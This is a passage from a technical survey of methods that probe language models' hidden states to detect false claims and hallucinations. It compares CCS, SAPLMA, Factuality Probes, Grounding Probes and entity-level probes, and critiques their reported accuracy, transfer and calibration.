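| Companies, layer 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

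A probe that gave the same answer with or without "not" would be right on only about 18% of the negated facts. The probes tested were right on 37% to 41%, which suggests that they often did this, but not always. Extra training helped, but the results were still far below those for ordinary sentences.

CCS did no better on the same material. Levinstein and Herrmann paired each sentence with its negation, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the minimum possible. The loss was very low, so training had worked as designed. At the last layer, the probe gave an average score of 0.97 to sentences without "not" and 0.04 to sentences with it. It had learned to detect negation, even though CCS subtracts each group's average activation to prevent this.

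They doubt that a better adjustment would solve the problem. A statement and its negation differ in many properties besides truth, such as whether most people believe them, and a probe for any of these properties could also have a low loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a pair, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either.

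Two results suggest that the failure on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann found came from how researchers trained the probes rather than from a general limit on hidden states. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city sentences to the training data improved accuracy on negated Spanish translations. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, designed a classifier to handle negation and report 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements and 95% on more complex lies. Levinstein and Herrmann's choice of layers may also have contributed to the failure. They read only about the last eight of 60 layers, whereas SAPLMA did best in the middle of Llama 2 and Marks and Tegmark also used a middle layer.

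The stability of CCS is still under study. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied it to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. Instead of facts, they used pairs of safe and harmful sentences, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They added "Yes" and "No" to each sentence and measured how often the probe contradicted itself:

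contradiction index = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

The index is high if the probe accepts both sentences or rejects both. For example, "yes" scores of 0.85 and 0.88 with "no" scores of 0.15 and 0.12 give an index of 0.77. "Yes" scores of 0.92 and 0.14 with "no" scores of 0.08 and 0.86 give an index of 0.20.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in pairs that differed only by a negation. This made the results worse in models that had separated safe from harmful sentences well, so CCS was probably responding to the meaning of "not" in those models rather than just to an extra word. The replacement had no such effect in the other models. Larger models gave more accurate results, and models trained to follow instructions gave more stable ones. These results are encouraging for CCS, but a probe can separate harmful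 sentences from safe ones without tracking factual truth.

### Plausible errors and the model's own answers

Random substitution produces false sentences that a language model would hardly ever write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested whether SAPLMA depends on such easy cases. They first repeated the original experiments and got almost the same results, with an average of 82.8% on Llama 2-7b compared with 83.0%.

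They then built a harder version of the dataset using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. For each fact, they filled the template with every possible value and computed the model's perplexity on each resulting sentence. They kept the fact only if the true sentence was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, a sign that the model had probably learned it. They drew the false sentence from candidates with perplexity below 1.1 times that of the true one. The false sentences were often more plausible to the model than the true ones.

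On the five topics in both versions, the average accuracy of the original Llama 2 probe at layer 16 fell from 83% to 74% on the harder sentences. On animals, it fell from 79% to 58%. Even when trained on the harder sentences, the probe averaged only 77%. So SAPLMA benefited from implausible errors, but it still worked much better than chance without them.

The results were much worse on text the models had written. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer quiz questions from TriviaQA, ten times per question. They kept only questions the model got right about half the time, and GPT-4o mini labeled the answers as right or wrong. They trained new probes on these answers and tested them on questions from quiz websites not used in training. Average accuracy was between 55% and 60% at every layer of both models, and changing the threshold did not help. Two other question sets gave similar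 results.

The choice of questions makes this test unusually strict. In an ordinary set of answers, a probe can do fairly well by detecting which questions are hard, because most answers to them are wrong. Here, every question had about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the probe had to tell right answers from wrong ones without that help. The selection also removed the facts that the models got right most reliably. The low accuracy therefore doesn't predict how the probes would do on a typical set of claims, but it shows how little they could detect when a model gave right and wrong answers about equally often. Both models were also small and already old by 2025.

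Changes in wording can also cause problems for these probes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests SAPLMA and other probes on altered versions of statements and argues that what the probes detect depends on superficial resemblance.

### Transfer between datasets

A checker will be used on claims unlike those in its training data, so it matters how well a probe trained on one dataset works on others. The largest of these comparisons is in *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum post by a researcher writing as mishajw. It compares eight ways of making a linear probe, including CCS and difference-of-means, across 18 datasets from three earlier studies. Mishajw trained about 1,500 probes on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and tested each on every dataset.

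The post reports "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best probe, a difference-of-means probe trained to recognize the categories of encyclopedia entries, recovered 92.8% on average. Difference-of-means with the correction for overlapping features transferred worst of the eight methods. Marks replied that he and Tegmark had also found the correction useful only on data similar to the training set.

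Recovered accuracy can make a weak probe look good. If the best probe on a two-choice dataset is 99% accurate, guessing recovers about 51%, but if the best probe is only 62.5% accurate, guessing recovers 80%. When commenters asked about this, mishajw answered that the reference accuracies had seemed sensible, but the post does not list them all. Most of the tests also counted a probe as right if it scored the correct answer to a question above an incorrect one. An extracted claim usually comes with no alternative, so a system has to judge the claim from its score alone, which is harder.

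Mishajw also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to check whether the probes were just detecting likely text. Of the probes that recovered more than 80%, 94.6% appeared to detect something more than likelihood. But many of them did worse on these questions than asking the model directly.

### Where in an answer the signal lies

The last token is an obvious place to probe a one-sentence statement. But a longer answer may give the important detail early and continue with something else, as in "It was Paris, a city I have always wanted to visit." *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) found that information about correctness is concentrated around the exact answer, here "Paris", and that probing there improves error detection.

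To locate the exact answer tokens, a language model is given the question and the long answer and asked to copy out the short answer. If the long answer does not address the question, the model returns "NO ANSWER". Otherwise, a program checks that the short answer appears in the long one and finds its position. The probe can then read four places: the token just before the exact answer, its first token, its last token and the token just after it.

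This procedure is a simple form of extraction that finds only one item per answer. A biography with 30 claims would need a location for each. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) avoids the separate search by training the detector itself to select the most informative tokens.

Orgad and colleagues are less optimistic than mishajw about transfer. Their probes did not work well across different kinds of task, and they conclude that models have no universal signal of truth. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Under either account, it is safer to train a probe on data that resembles the claims it will check.

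### From ready-made sentences to extracted claims

Atomic claims have the same form as the sentences in these experiments, so a system that restates each claim can use the same probes with few changes. Restating also solves a problem that Azaria and Mitchell raised: in a longer answer, the hidden states after a sentence also reflect the sentences before it, whether correct or incorrect. They suggested subtracting the hidden state at the end of the previous sentence, but did not test this.

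Labeling examples turned out to be worth the effort. The systems compared at the start of this report all train on labeled examples, and none uses CCS. CCS would also need two passes through the model for each claim, one for "Yes" and one for "No".

Template sentences are easier to check than extracted claims, mainly because their errors tend to be larger. A random value from a table might put the opening of the Eiffel Tower in 1603, whereas a language model is more likely to write 1899, which is wrong by only ten years. The tables also contain mostly well-documented facts, while many claims in a biography concern people or events that the model barely encountered in training. If the model never learned a fact, its hidden states contain no signal that a probe could use to check the claim.

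Templates also give nearly every sentence a definite truth value, which model-written sentences can lack. The judges marked one of the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day", as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. Extraction can create more such cases by dropping a date or condition. Role-play causes a different kind of uncertainty. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many of the eight existing probes they tested fail when a model adopts a persona with false beliefs.

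The datasets are about half true and half false, so a threshold chosen on them may not suit claims with a different proportion of true statements. A change in the type of sentence can also shift the scores, even when that proportion stays about the same. Azaria and Mitchell had to raise their threshold to about 0.88 for new sentences that were also split almost evenly between true and false. Anyone applying a probe trained on ready-made sentences to extracted claims therefore needs some labeled extracted claims to set the threshold and measure accuracy.

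## Restating each claim and probing the restatement

Probes trained on ready-made sentences often do worse on claims that a language model wrote. One remedy is to train on extracted claims instead. Han and colleagues did this at scale by having a search-based verifier label the claims, and they call the resulting classifiers Factuality Probes.

### Training and scoring

Training a Factuality Probe takes five steps:

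1. A generator, such as Llama 3.1 8B, answers each prompt in up to 512 tokens.
2. An auxiliary model, GPT-4o-mini, splits each answer into atomic claims, rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, and drops irrelevant ones.
3. The generator or a smaller model processes each claim as a new sentence, and the program saves the hidden state of the last token.
4. A retrieval-based verifier looks for evidence and labels each claim 1 (supported) or 0 (not supported).
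5. A training program fits a classifier that predicts the labels from the hidden states.

The main classifier is sparse logistic regression, the linear probe with a second penalty on its weights. Training minimizes

(average logistic loss over the claims) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

A larger λ leaves fewer weights in use. XGBoost, the alternative, sums the outputs of 1,000 small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can capture combinations, such as a number in the hidden state that matters only when another is low. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, both kinds of classifier had a best AUROC between 0.79 and 0.80 on held-out claims, whether they read one layer or five neighboring layers.

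To score a new answer, the program repeats the first three steps and then runs the trained probe instead of the verifier. The false claim about Alexander Vovin scored 0.48. The generator had written that "he is a fellow" of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and GPT-4o-mini restated this as "Alexander Vovin was a fellow", which replaced the pronoun with his name but also changed the tense.

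The spans that the program colors in the original answer can't overlap. If an answer says that someone "won prizes in 1999 and 2009", the words "won prizes" belong to both claims, but they take the color of whichever claim the program found first.

### How well the probes rank claims

Han and colleagues trained their probes on answers to prompts from LongFact, a dataset covering 38 subject areas, and tested them on biographies of 30 people from the FActScore dataset. The test therefore measures whether a probe still works on a different kind of text. They also applied each probe to biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states are not available.

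| Model that the probe reads | Training claims | AUROC on the model's own claims | AUROC on GPT-4o-mini's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,531 | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,374 | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4,204 | 0.745 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,469 | 0.758 | 0.708 |

Even the best of these probes ranks a false claim above a true one about a quarter of the time. It is accurate enough to help choose which claims a person should check first, but not to replace that check.

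Han and colleagues conclude that detection improves steadily with model size. On the models' own claims, detection improves by only 0.032 for a model 135 times larger, and size may not explain all of that improvement. The larger models' probes were trained on up to three times as many claims, and each probe in that column scored a different set of biographies.

A further test, on older biographies that people had labeled for FActScore, did not show the same trend. The 8-billion-parameter model's probe had an AUROC of 0.732 on claims by InstructGPT and 0.698 on claims by ChatGPT, while the 70-billion-parameter model's probe had 0.701 and 0.650. Every probe did worst on claims by PerplexityAI, at 0.551 to 0.628. PerplexityAI writes its answers using a search engine, so its errors may come from copying the wrong page. A probe on another model's memory of the facts is poorly suited to detecting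 such errors.

The choice of token made a large difference. On held-out training claims from Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.551 at the first token, 0.771 at the second-last and 0.797 at the last.

The choice of training data also mattered. When Han and colleagues trained the 8B probe on LongFact, its best AUROC was 0.80 on held-out LongFact claims and 0.75 on biographies. When they trained it on biographies, its best AUROC was 0.86 on held-out biography claims but only 0.71 on LongFact. Biographies repeat the same few kinds of fact (birthplaces, jobs, awards), so a probe trained on them can probably learn patterns that don't carry over to other subjects. The held-out results are also likely to be too high, because the researchers pooled the claims from all topics before splitting them, and claims about the same topic could therefore appear in both the training and held-out sets.

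### Sampling and direct questions as alternatives

The strongest competing method in these tests used sampling. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) draws five or ten answers to the same prompt, extracts the claims, merges duplicates, and builds a graph linking each claim to every answer that implies it. The simplest score is the share of answers that a claim is linked to, so a claim implied by eight answers out of ten gets 0.8. The paper's preferred score, closeness centrality, measures how few links separate a claim from everything else in the graph. False claims tend to be farther from the rest.

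Han and colleagues found that their probes ranked claims about as well as closeness centrality and better than several other methods, including semantic entropy. On the 405-billion-parameter model, the probe used about one hundredth of the computation that closeness centrality needed with ten answers. Closeness centrality has to compare many claims with many answers, and in the worst case the computation grows with the square of the number of answers. All of the methods still need an auxiliary model to extract the claims, so the probe saves computation only in the scoring.

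The finding that probes match sampling depends on how Han and colleagues ran the sampling methods. In tests on FActScore biographies, Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.857 for closeness centrality on Llama-3-70B with five answers and 0.867 with ten. Both scores are well above the probe's 0.745 on Llama 3.1 70B. However, Jiang and colleagues pooled claims from five answers and left out subjective ones. A claim that appears in only one of the five is easy to rank low, so their test may have been easier.

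Another simple alternative is to ask the model. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extracted claims from Llama-3-8B's answers, labeled them with Google Search, and compared a small neural-network probe with several other methods. The table gives balanced accuracy. The prompting methods need no training, so they have no separate result for the change of dataset.

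| Method | LongFact | Biographies | Trained on LongFact, tested on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model "true or false" | 69.9% | 72.3% | – |
| Ask it to reason first | 74.9% | 74.8% | – |
| Probe | 74.4% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Fine-tune the model to judge claims | 76.1% | 78.2% | 74.7% |

When the training and test data were of the same kind, the probe scored about five points higher than simply asking the model whether the claim was true or false. When the probe was trained on LongFact and tested on biographies, the same change that Han and colleagues tested, it scored slightly lower than the direct question. Asking the model to reason first scored almost four points higher than the transferred probe but takes more computation. The LongFact test set had only a few hundred claims, so differences of a point or two on that set could be due to chance.

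Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that their probes beat two methods based on questioning the model. Their prompts also differed, and one first had the model brainstorm alternative answers to a question about the claim. The result seems to depend on such details, so a team considering a probe should use its own data to compare the probe with simply asking the model about each claim.

### What the calibration figure measures

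Han and colleagues describe their probes as well calibrated. Their evidence is a graph showing what share of the remaining claims are true as a program rejects the lowest-scoring ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share is 71.4% before any rejection and rises as the program rejects more claims. It also rises for the 8B model and Google's Gemma 2 9B.

Such a curve depends only on the order of the scores. In an invented example, a probe gives 0.95 to 50 claims, of which 35 are true, and 0.60 to another 50, of which 15 are true. Rejecting the lower group raises the share of true claims from 50% to 70%, so the curve looks good. But the scores exceed the actual share of true claims by 0.25 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error (ECE), here 0.275. A user who read 0.95 as a probability would expect two or three errors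 in the first group and get 15.

The graph is also a poor way to compare models. Only 33.5% of Llama 3.2 3B's claims were true to begin with, so even with a perfectly calibrated probe, the program would have to reject many of them before most of the rest were true. Han and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the probe on this model is less well calibrated, because those left beat chance only after the program had rejected more than 70% of the claims.

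There is reason to expect poor calibration in this test, because the share of true claims is much higher in LongFact than in the biographies. When Qin and colleagues labeled a sample of LongFact claims from Llama-3-8B, about 91% were true (2,394 factual, 223 not). In the biographies by Llama 3.1 8B that Han and colleagues used for testing, 54% were true. A probe whose average score matched the 91% would have to give much lower scores on biographies, and it isn't trained to do that. Han and colleagues do not report the direct test of calibration, which is to group claims by score and compare each group's average score with its share of true claims.

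An editor who wants at least 90% of the published claims to be true can use the rejection curve to find the share of claims to reject, provided that the new text resembles the test biographies. Jiang and colleagues also wanted to filter out false claims, and they deliberately chose ranking measures over calibration.

### Search results as training labels

Automatic labels make this method affordable. Han and colleagues measured a cost of $6.60 per 1,000 claims for web-based checking. At that rate, labeling 4,469 claims costs about $30, about two-thirds of it for search queries. Min and colleagues paid people about $4 to annotate a single biography.

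Han and colleagues treat the verifier as an oracle, but they are not entirely clear about which verifier labeled the training claims. In the text, they describe web searches for LongFact, but in a table of claim counts they credit the ratings to the method of Jiang and colleagues, who gave GPT-4-Turbo the relevant Wikipedia page and had it choose between "true", "false" and "subjective".

"False" labels are harder to get right than "true" ones. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) compares human labels on 176 claims with labels from a version of GPT-4o that can search the web. The model's "false" and "unverifiable" labels were much less reliable than its "true" labels, so the researchers rechecked every one of them by hand.

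Claims are hard to label partly because an encyclopedia rarely states that something did not happen. No article is likely to say that Vovin was not a fellow of an academy, so a verifier has to infer the claim's label from its absence. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. In seven cases, the main evidence was that the page omitted something it should have mentioned. Nine others were subjective, irrelevant or wrongly annotated. For a separate sample of 30 unsupported claims by ChatGPT about little-known people, the researchers searched the whole web and found that three were true.

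Automatic verifiers also make the opposite mistake and accept unsupported claims. The verifier that judged individual claims best in the FActScore study was ChatGPT with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and most of its errors were of this kind. In a sample of 30 errors, 70% occurred because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim.

*VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a model on another verifier's output and warns that that verifier's errors can pass into the trained model. Random mistakes in a probe's training labels mostly add noise, but if a verifier regularly marks obscure true claims as unsupported, the probe can learn to give obscure claims low scores. A test with labels from a similar verifier would then count those low scores as correct.

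One remedy is a second search. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a verifier that first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, the verifier rewrites it to make sense on its own and checks it with Google. This should confirm some true claims that Wikipedia omits, with fewer web searches than checking every claim on Google.

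### Claims scored one at a time

A Factuality Probe scores each claim independently of the others. If a biography gives two different birth years, both claims could get high scores, even though at least one must be false. Han and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the truth of one claim often affects how likely another is to be true. For example, if the generated text mixes up two people with the same name, most of its claims about the person's career will be wrong.

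Restating a claim also removes its position in the answer, which is a clue to its accuracy. Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography were less accurate for all three systems they studied. They suggest this happens because early claims tend to state common facts such as nationality, and because early errors lead to later ones.

The test results are also less certain than they would be if the claims were independent. The 2,138 test claims from the largest Llama model concern only 30 people, and a different 30 could give a noticeably different AUROC.

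### Changing the hidden states

Han and colleagues also tried using their probes to prevent errors. The sparse probes put most of their weight on a few numbers in the hidden state, which the researchers call neurons. This let the researchers pick out five neurons per model whose values differed between supported and unsupported claims. In Llama 3.1 8B, one such neuron in layer 14 averaged 0.323 on supported claims and 0.214 on unsupported ones, though the values overlap heavily, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in each group. During generation, the researchers held this neuron at 0.727, near the top of its range for supported claims, and fixed the other four in the same way.

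| Model | FActScore before | FActScore after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.6% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.6% | 62.7% |

Scores on LongFact also rose for the two models tested there, so all six changes were improvements, and a test on the six pairs gave p < 0.01. But each FActScore result comes from biographies of only ten people, and scores vary a lot with the choice of people. The unmodified 70B model scored 71.4% on the 30 people in the main test and 56.8% on these ten. FActScore also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by making fewer or safer claims. Han and colleagues don't report how many claims the modified models made in these biographies, or what happens when they fix other neurons instead. The experiment suggests that the values of the chosen neurons influence what the model writes, but not that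 they represent truth.

### Reading a model that did not write the claim

A restated claim is ordinary text, so any model with accessible hidden states can process it. Han and colleagues tested this by running smaller Llama models on claims from larger ones. The table gives AUROC.

| Model that the probe reads | 3B model's claims | 8B model's claims | 70B model's claims | 405B model's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
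| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.767 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 0.745 | 0.773 |

On the 405B model's claims, its own probe had an AUROC of 0.758, and the 8B model did about as well with one-fiftieth of the parameters. Only the 3B model was clearly worse. These results are not very surprising, because even when the same model generates and reads the claims, the probe uses hidden states from a new pass over the restated claim, not those from when the model wrote the original text. The generator's only advantage is what it has learned about the subject, and a smaller model trained on similar text may have learned much of the same. Success across models is therefore weak evidence about whether the generator represented a claim as false when it wrote it.

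Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found a similar pattern without restating the claims. They trained classifiers to find the token where a hallucination begins. On text generated by Mistral 7B, hidden states from the smaller SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) gave better results than Mistral's own with three of five classifiers and worse results with the other two. The best scores were 0.242 and 0.221 on a precision-recall measure where guessing gives 0.005. The test contained only 57 such tokens and was run once, so it shows at most that the smaller model was competitive.

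Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built their method around a separate reader, which they call an observer. Han and colleagues had published results from probing a model other than the generator in 2025, though Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that does this. The two systems differ mainly in what they check. A Grounding Probe detects whether passages retrieved by a search system support the response, not whether the response is true.

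The observer processes the passages, the question and the response together, without generating anything. The program averages the hidden states of all the response tokens at a middle layer, compresses the average to 512 numbers, and applies logistic regression. People created the labels by marking unsupported text in 15,090 responses. The method does not extract claims, so it gives the whole response a single score, which is the probability that at least some of the response is unsupported.

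On 2,700 test responses, AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Asking the same observers directly whether anything was unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, though Rathmayr and colleagues tried just one prompt. Leaving one generator out of the training data changed AUROC by about 0.02 at most, so the probe does not seem to depend on training with a particular generator's style, though all six generators date from 2023.

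Averaging over tokens was much better than reading the second-last token, by at least 0.1 when each used its best layer. Han and colleagues did well with a single token, but each of their texts was one short claim. In a response of several sentences, the unsupported part may be far from the end.

Unlike Han and colleagues, Rathmayr and colleagues measured calibration directly. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.073 to 0.088 on the full test set, where 34.9% of responses contained something unsupported, and reached 0.121 on individual task types. A threshold of 0.5 worked badly when errors were rare. For the two generators with an error rate near 10%, F1 fell to about 0.40, compared with 0.763 for the same probe overall.

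Grounding Probes and Factuality Probes do different tasks, so the higher AUROC of Grounding Probes doesn't mean they are better fact-checkers. An observer can compare a text with the evidence it is given, while a model that reads a restated claim has only what it learned in training. Probes trained for one task also do poorly on the other. When Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on whether answers to quiz-style questions were correct, without any passages, the probes had an AUROC of only 0.642 to 0.723 at detecting unsupported responses. Some of that gap came from other differences in the setup, but it was still at least 0.08 in the closest comparison.

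## Checking names, dates and claims in the original tokens

Restating a claim gives a probe a clean sentence, but the system has to wait for the claim and then use another model to rewrite it. Probing the original tokens avoids the second pass over a restated sentence, because the classifier uses internal states the model already computed while writing. But to train the classifier, researchers need to know which tokens each label applies to. Obeso and colleagues solved this by labeling names, dates and similar items instead of claims, while Shelmanov and colleagues kept claims but recorded which tokens each one came from.

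### Labels from a web search

Obeso and colleagues needed long answers full of specific details, but found that the prompts in LongFact often produced vague ones. They wrote a set about ten times larger, LongFact++, which covers 1,000 narrow topics, biographies, requests for citations and American court cases.

Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, then checked each answer with a web search. Its instructions were to copy out each entity word for word, look for evidence, and label the entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity has to be both real and correct in its sentence, so a real date attached to the wrong event counts as an error. Copying word for word lets a program find the entity's tokens in the answer. The program discards any entity it can't find, because Claude occasionally flagged text that the answer didn't contain.

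A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In a larger test, the researchers planted 904 errors in 100 passages adapted from Wikipedia, and Claude caught 729 (80.6%). It missed the other 175 because it never picked them out as entities, and it correctly labeled every planted error that it did pick out. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

False hallucination labels matter most when errors are rare. If 20 out of 100 entities in a text were false, these rates would produce about 16 correct hallucination labels and 13 incorrect ones. Obeso and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, label 224 test answers. Measured against those labels, the AUROC of their probes was only about 0.01 higher, but the two labeling models come from the same company and may make similar mistakes.

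### Training when only one token is wrong

An entity can be longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the token "02" is wrong. Labeling every token in the phrase as a hallucination would teach the probe to flag "born in". The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of the token losses) + ω × (sum of the entity losses)

Each token loss is the logistic loss for one token. An entity loss is the logistic loss for the highest-scoring token in the entity. Suppose the probe scores three tokens of a false entity 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 (invented figures). The token losses are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, so the first part of the formula raises the scores of the first two tokens, even though they are harmless. The entity loss is only 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the entity were true, the entity loss would be 2.30, so a true entity has a low entity loss only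 if all its tokens score low.

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token early on and later concentrates on the most informative token in each entity. The first part of the loss treats tokens outside any entity as correct, even though Claude missed some errors there. To reduce the effect of these wrong labels, Obeso and colleagues gave tokens inside entities ten times as much weight.

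### Linear probes and adapters

Obeso and colleagues trained two kinds of detector. One is a linear probe, which leaves the language model unchanged. The other combines a probe with low-rank adapters (LoRA) in the layers before it. Each adapter is the product of two thin trainable matrices, and is added to one of the model's weight matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The adapters change the hidden states so that the probe can separate true and false entities more easily. This means a detector with adapters is not strictly a probe, and it can change what the model writes.

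The adapters in the main results were trained with only a weak restraint on changes to the model's output. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 70.9% to 67.4%. When GPT-4.1 compared the adapted model's answers with the original's, the adapted model won only 34.4% of the time. With a stronger penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities, MMLU accuracy was 71.2% and the win rate was 52.8%. The AUROC for detection fell only from 0.894 to 0.890, so adapters can improve detection without making the model worse.

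### Results on long and short answers

The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. HealthBench contains medical questions and MATH contains mathematics problems, and neither was in the training data. TriviaQA has short quiz answers. The last column gives the share of false entities in LongFact that each method catches at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| Method | LongFact (AUROC) | HealthBench (AUROC) | TriviaQA (AUROC) | MATH (AUROC) | Recall at 10% false alarms, LongFact |
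|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 | 72% |

The probes clearly beat both measures of uncertainty on long answers. But if 20 of 100 entities were again false, the probe with adapters would catch about 14 of them and also flag 8 true ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues conclude that it is not reliable enough for practical use.

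Long answers were harder for semantic entropy than short ones. To score an entity, the program cut the answer off just before it, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings differed. The continuations can differ even if the model can state the fact correctly, because they may mention something else at that point. On short questions, where the subject is fixed, simpler methods did better. With the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, token entropy (the spread of the next-token probabilities) had an AUROC of 0.938, against 0.918 for the linear probe.

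The way the researchers chose the questions also raised the TriviaQA scores. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. Servedio and colleagues, whose results were much weaker, used questions that the model got right about half the time. An ordinary set of questions would include both kinds.

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, but they are a poor substitute for them in training. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on short ones by less than 0.05.

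Asking the model directly worked fairly well on quiz answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89. On sentences from long answers, the AUROCs fell to 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning the model for the task helped only slightly.

A more flexible probe may improve on these results, but the evidence is unclear. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained a small neural network on the same kind of labels. On LongFact, they report an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. Recall at a 10% false alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%, which gives little reason to prefer the network. The network's AUROC and recall are also hard to reconcile, because a detector with a normally shaped ROC curve and that recall can have an AUROC of at most about 0.94. Their accuracy figures are identical to their AUROCs to four decimal places, which suggests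 an error in the table.

### Checking another model's answers

Obeso and colleagues also ran each model's detector on answers from four other models. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value when the model checked its own answers. Larger models made better detectors, and answers from smaller models were easier to check. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state true facts that a smaller detector never learned. The larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of their advantage.

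*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) found a similar pattern with detectors that score a whole answer. The largest detector was usually the best choice whichever model wrote the answer, although each detector did best on its own model's answers. As with restated claims, little of the signal seems to be specific to the model that wrote the answer.

Detectors for different models can also share training data. A detector for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labeled answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as when trained on Mistral's own. A team could therefore pay for web-based labels once and use them for several models.

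Probes transfer less reliably to a different task. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and tested them on the third, where AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.57. The good result on MATH in the table above shows that such transfer can work.

### Matching a claim to its tokens

Shelmanov and colleagues wanted to score whole claims without restating them, so they needed to know which tokens express each claim. They took their extraction prompts from *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024). In that system, GPT-4 splits an answer into atomic claims, and a program maps the words of each claim back to the answer.

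The tokens that make up a claim may not be next to each other. If a biography says that Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards, a Golden Globe and an Emmy, the claim about the Emmy includes the words "has won" and "an Emmy" but not the awards listed between them.

For one model, Vicuna 13B, about 5% of claims couldn't be matched to the text because the extractor declined to answer or used words that were not in it. Fadeeva and colleagues left these claims out, which in practice would mean leaving them unchecked. But a failed match can also be a useful warning. If the extractor corrects a date, the new date won't match anything in the answer, so the program should detect the change.

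### What an uncertainty head reads

Shelmanov and colleagues call their classifier an uncertainty head. For each token, it uses the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities and a set of attention weights, which show how strongly the model drew on each earlier token at that step. The head takes the weights on the two preceding tokens from every attention unit in every layer, a total of 2,048 numbers for Mistral 7B.

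Scoring a claim then takes four steps:

1. A small network compresses the numbers for each token.
2. The program adds one learned vector to tokens that belong to the claim and a different one to all the others.
3. A small transformer, the same kind of network as the language model itself, processes the tokens together, so the result for each can depend on the others.
4. The program averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a final network turns the average into a score. A high score means that the claim is probably unsupported.

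The head has about 10 million parameters and adds about 5% to the time needed to generate the text, not counting claim extraction.

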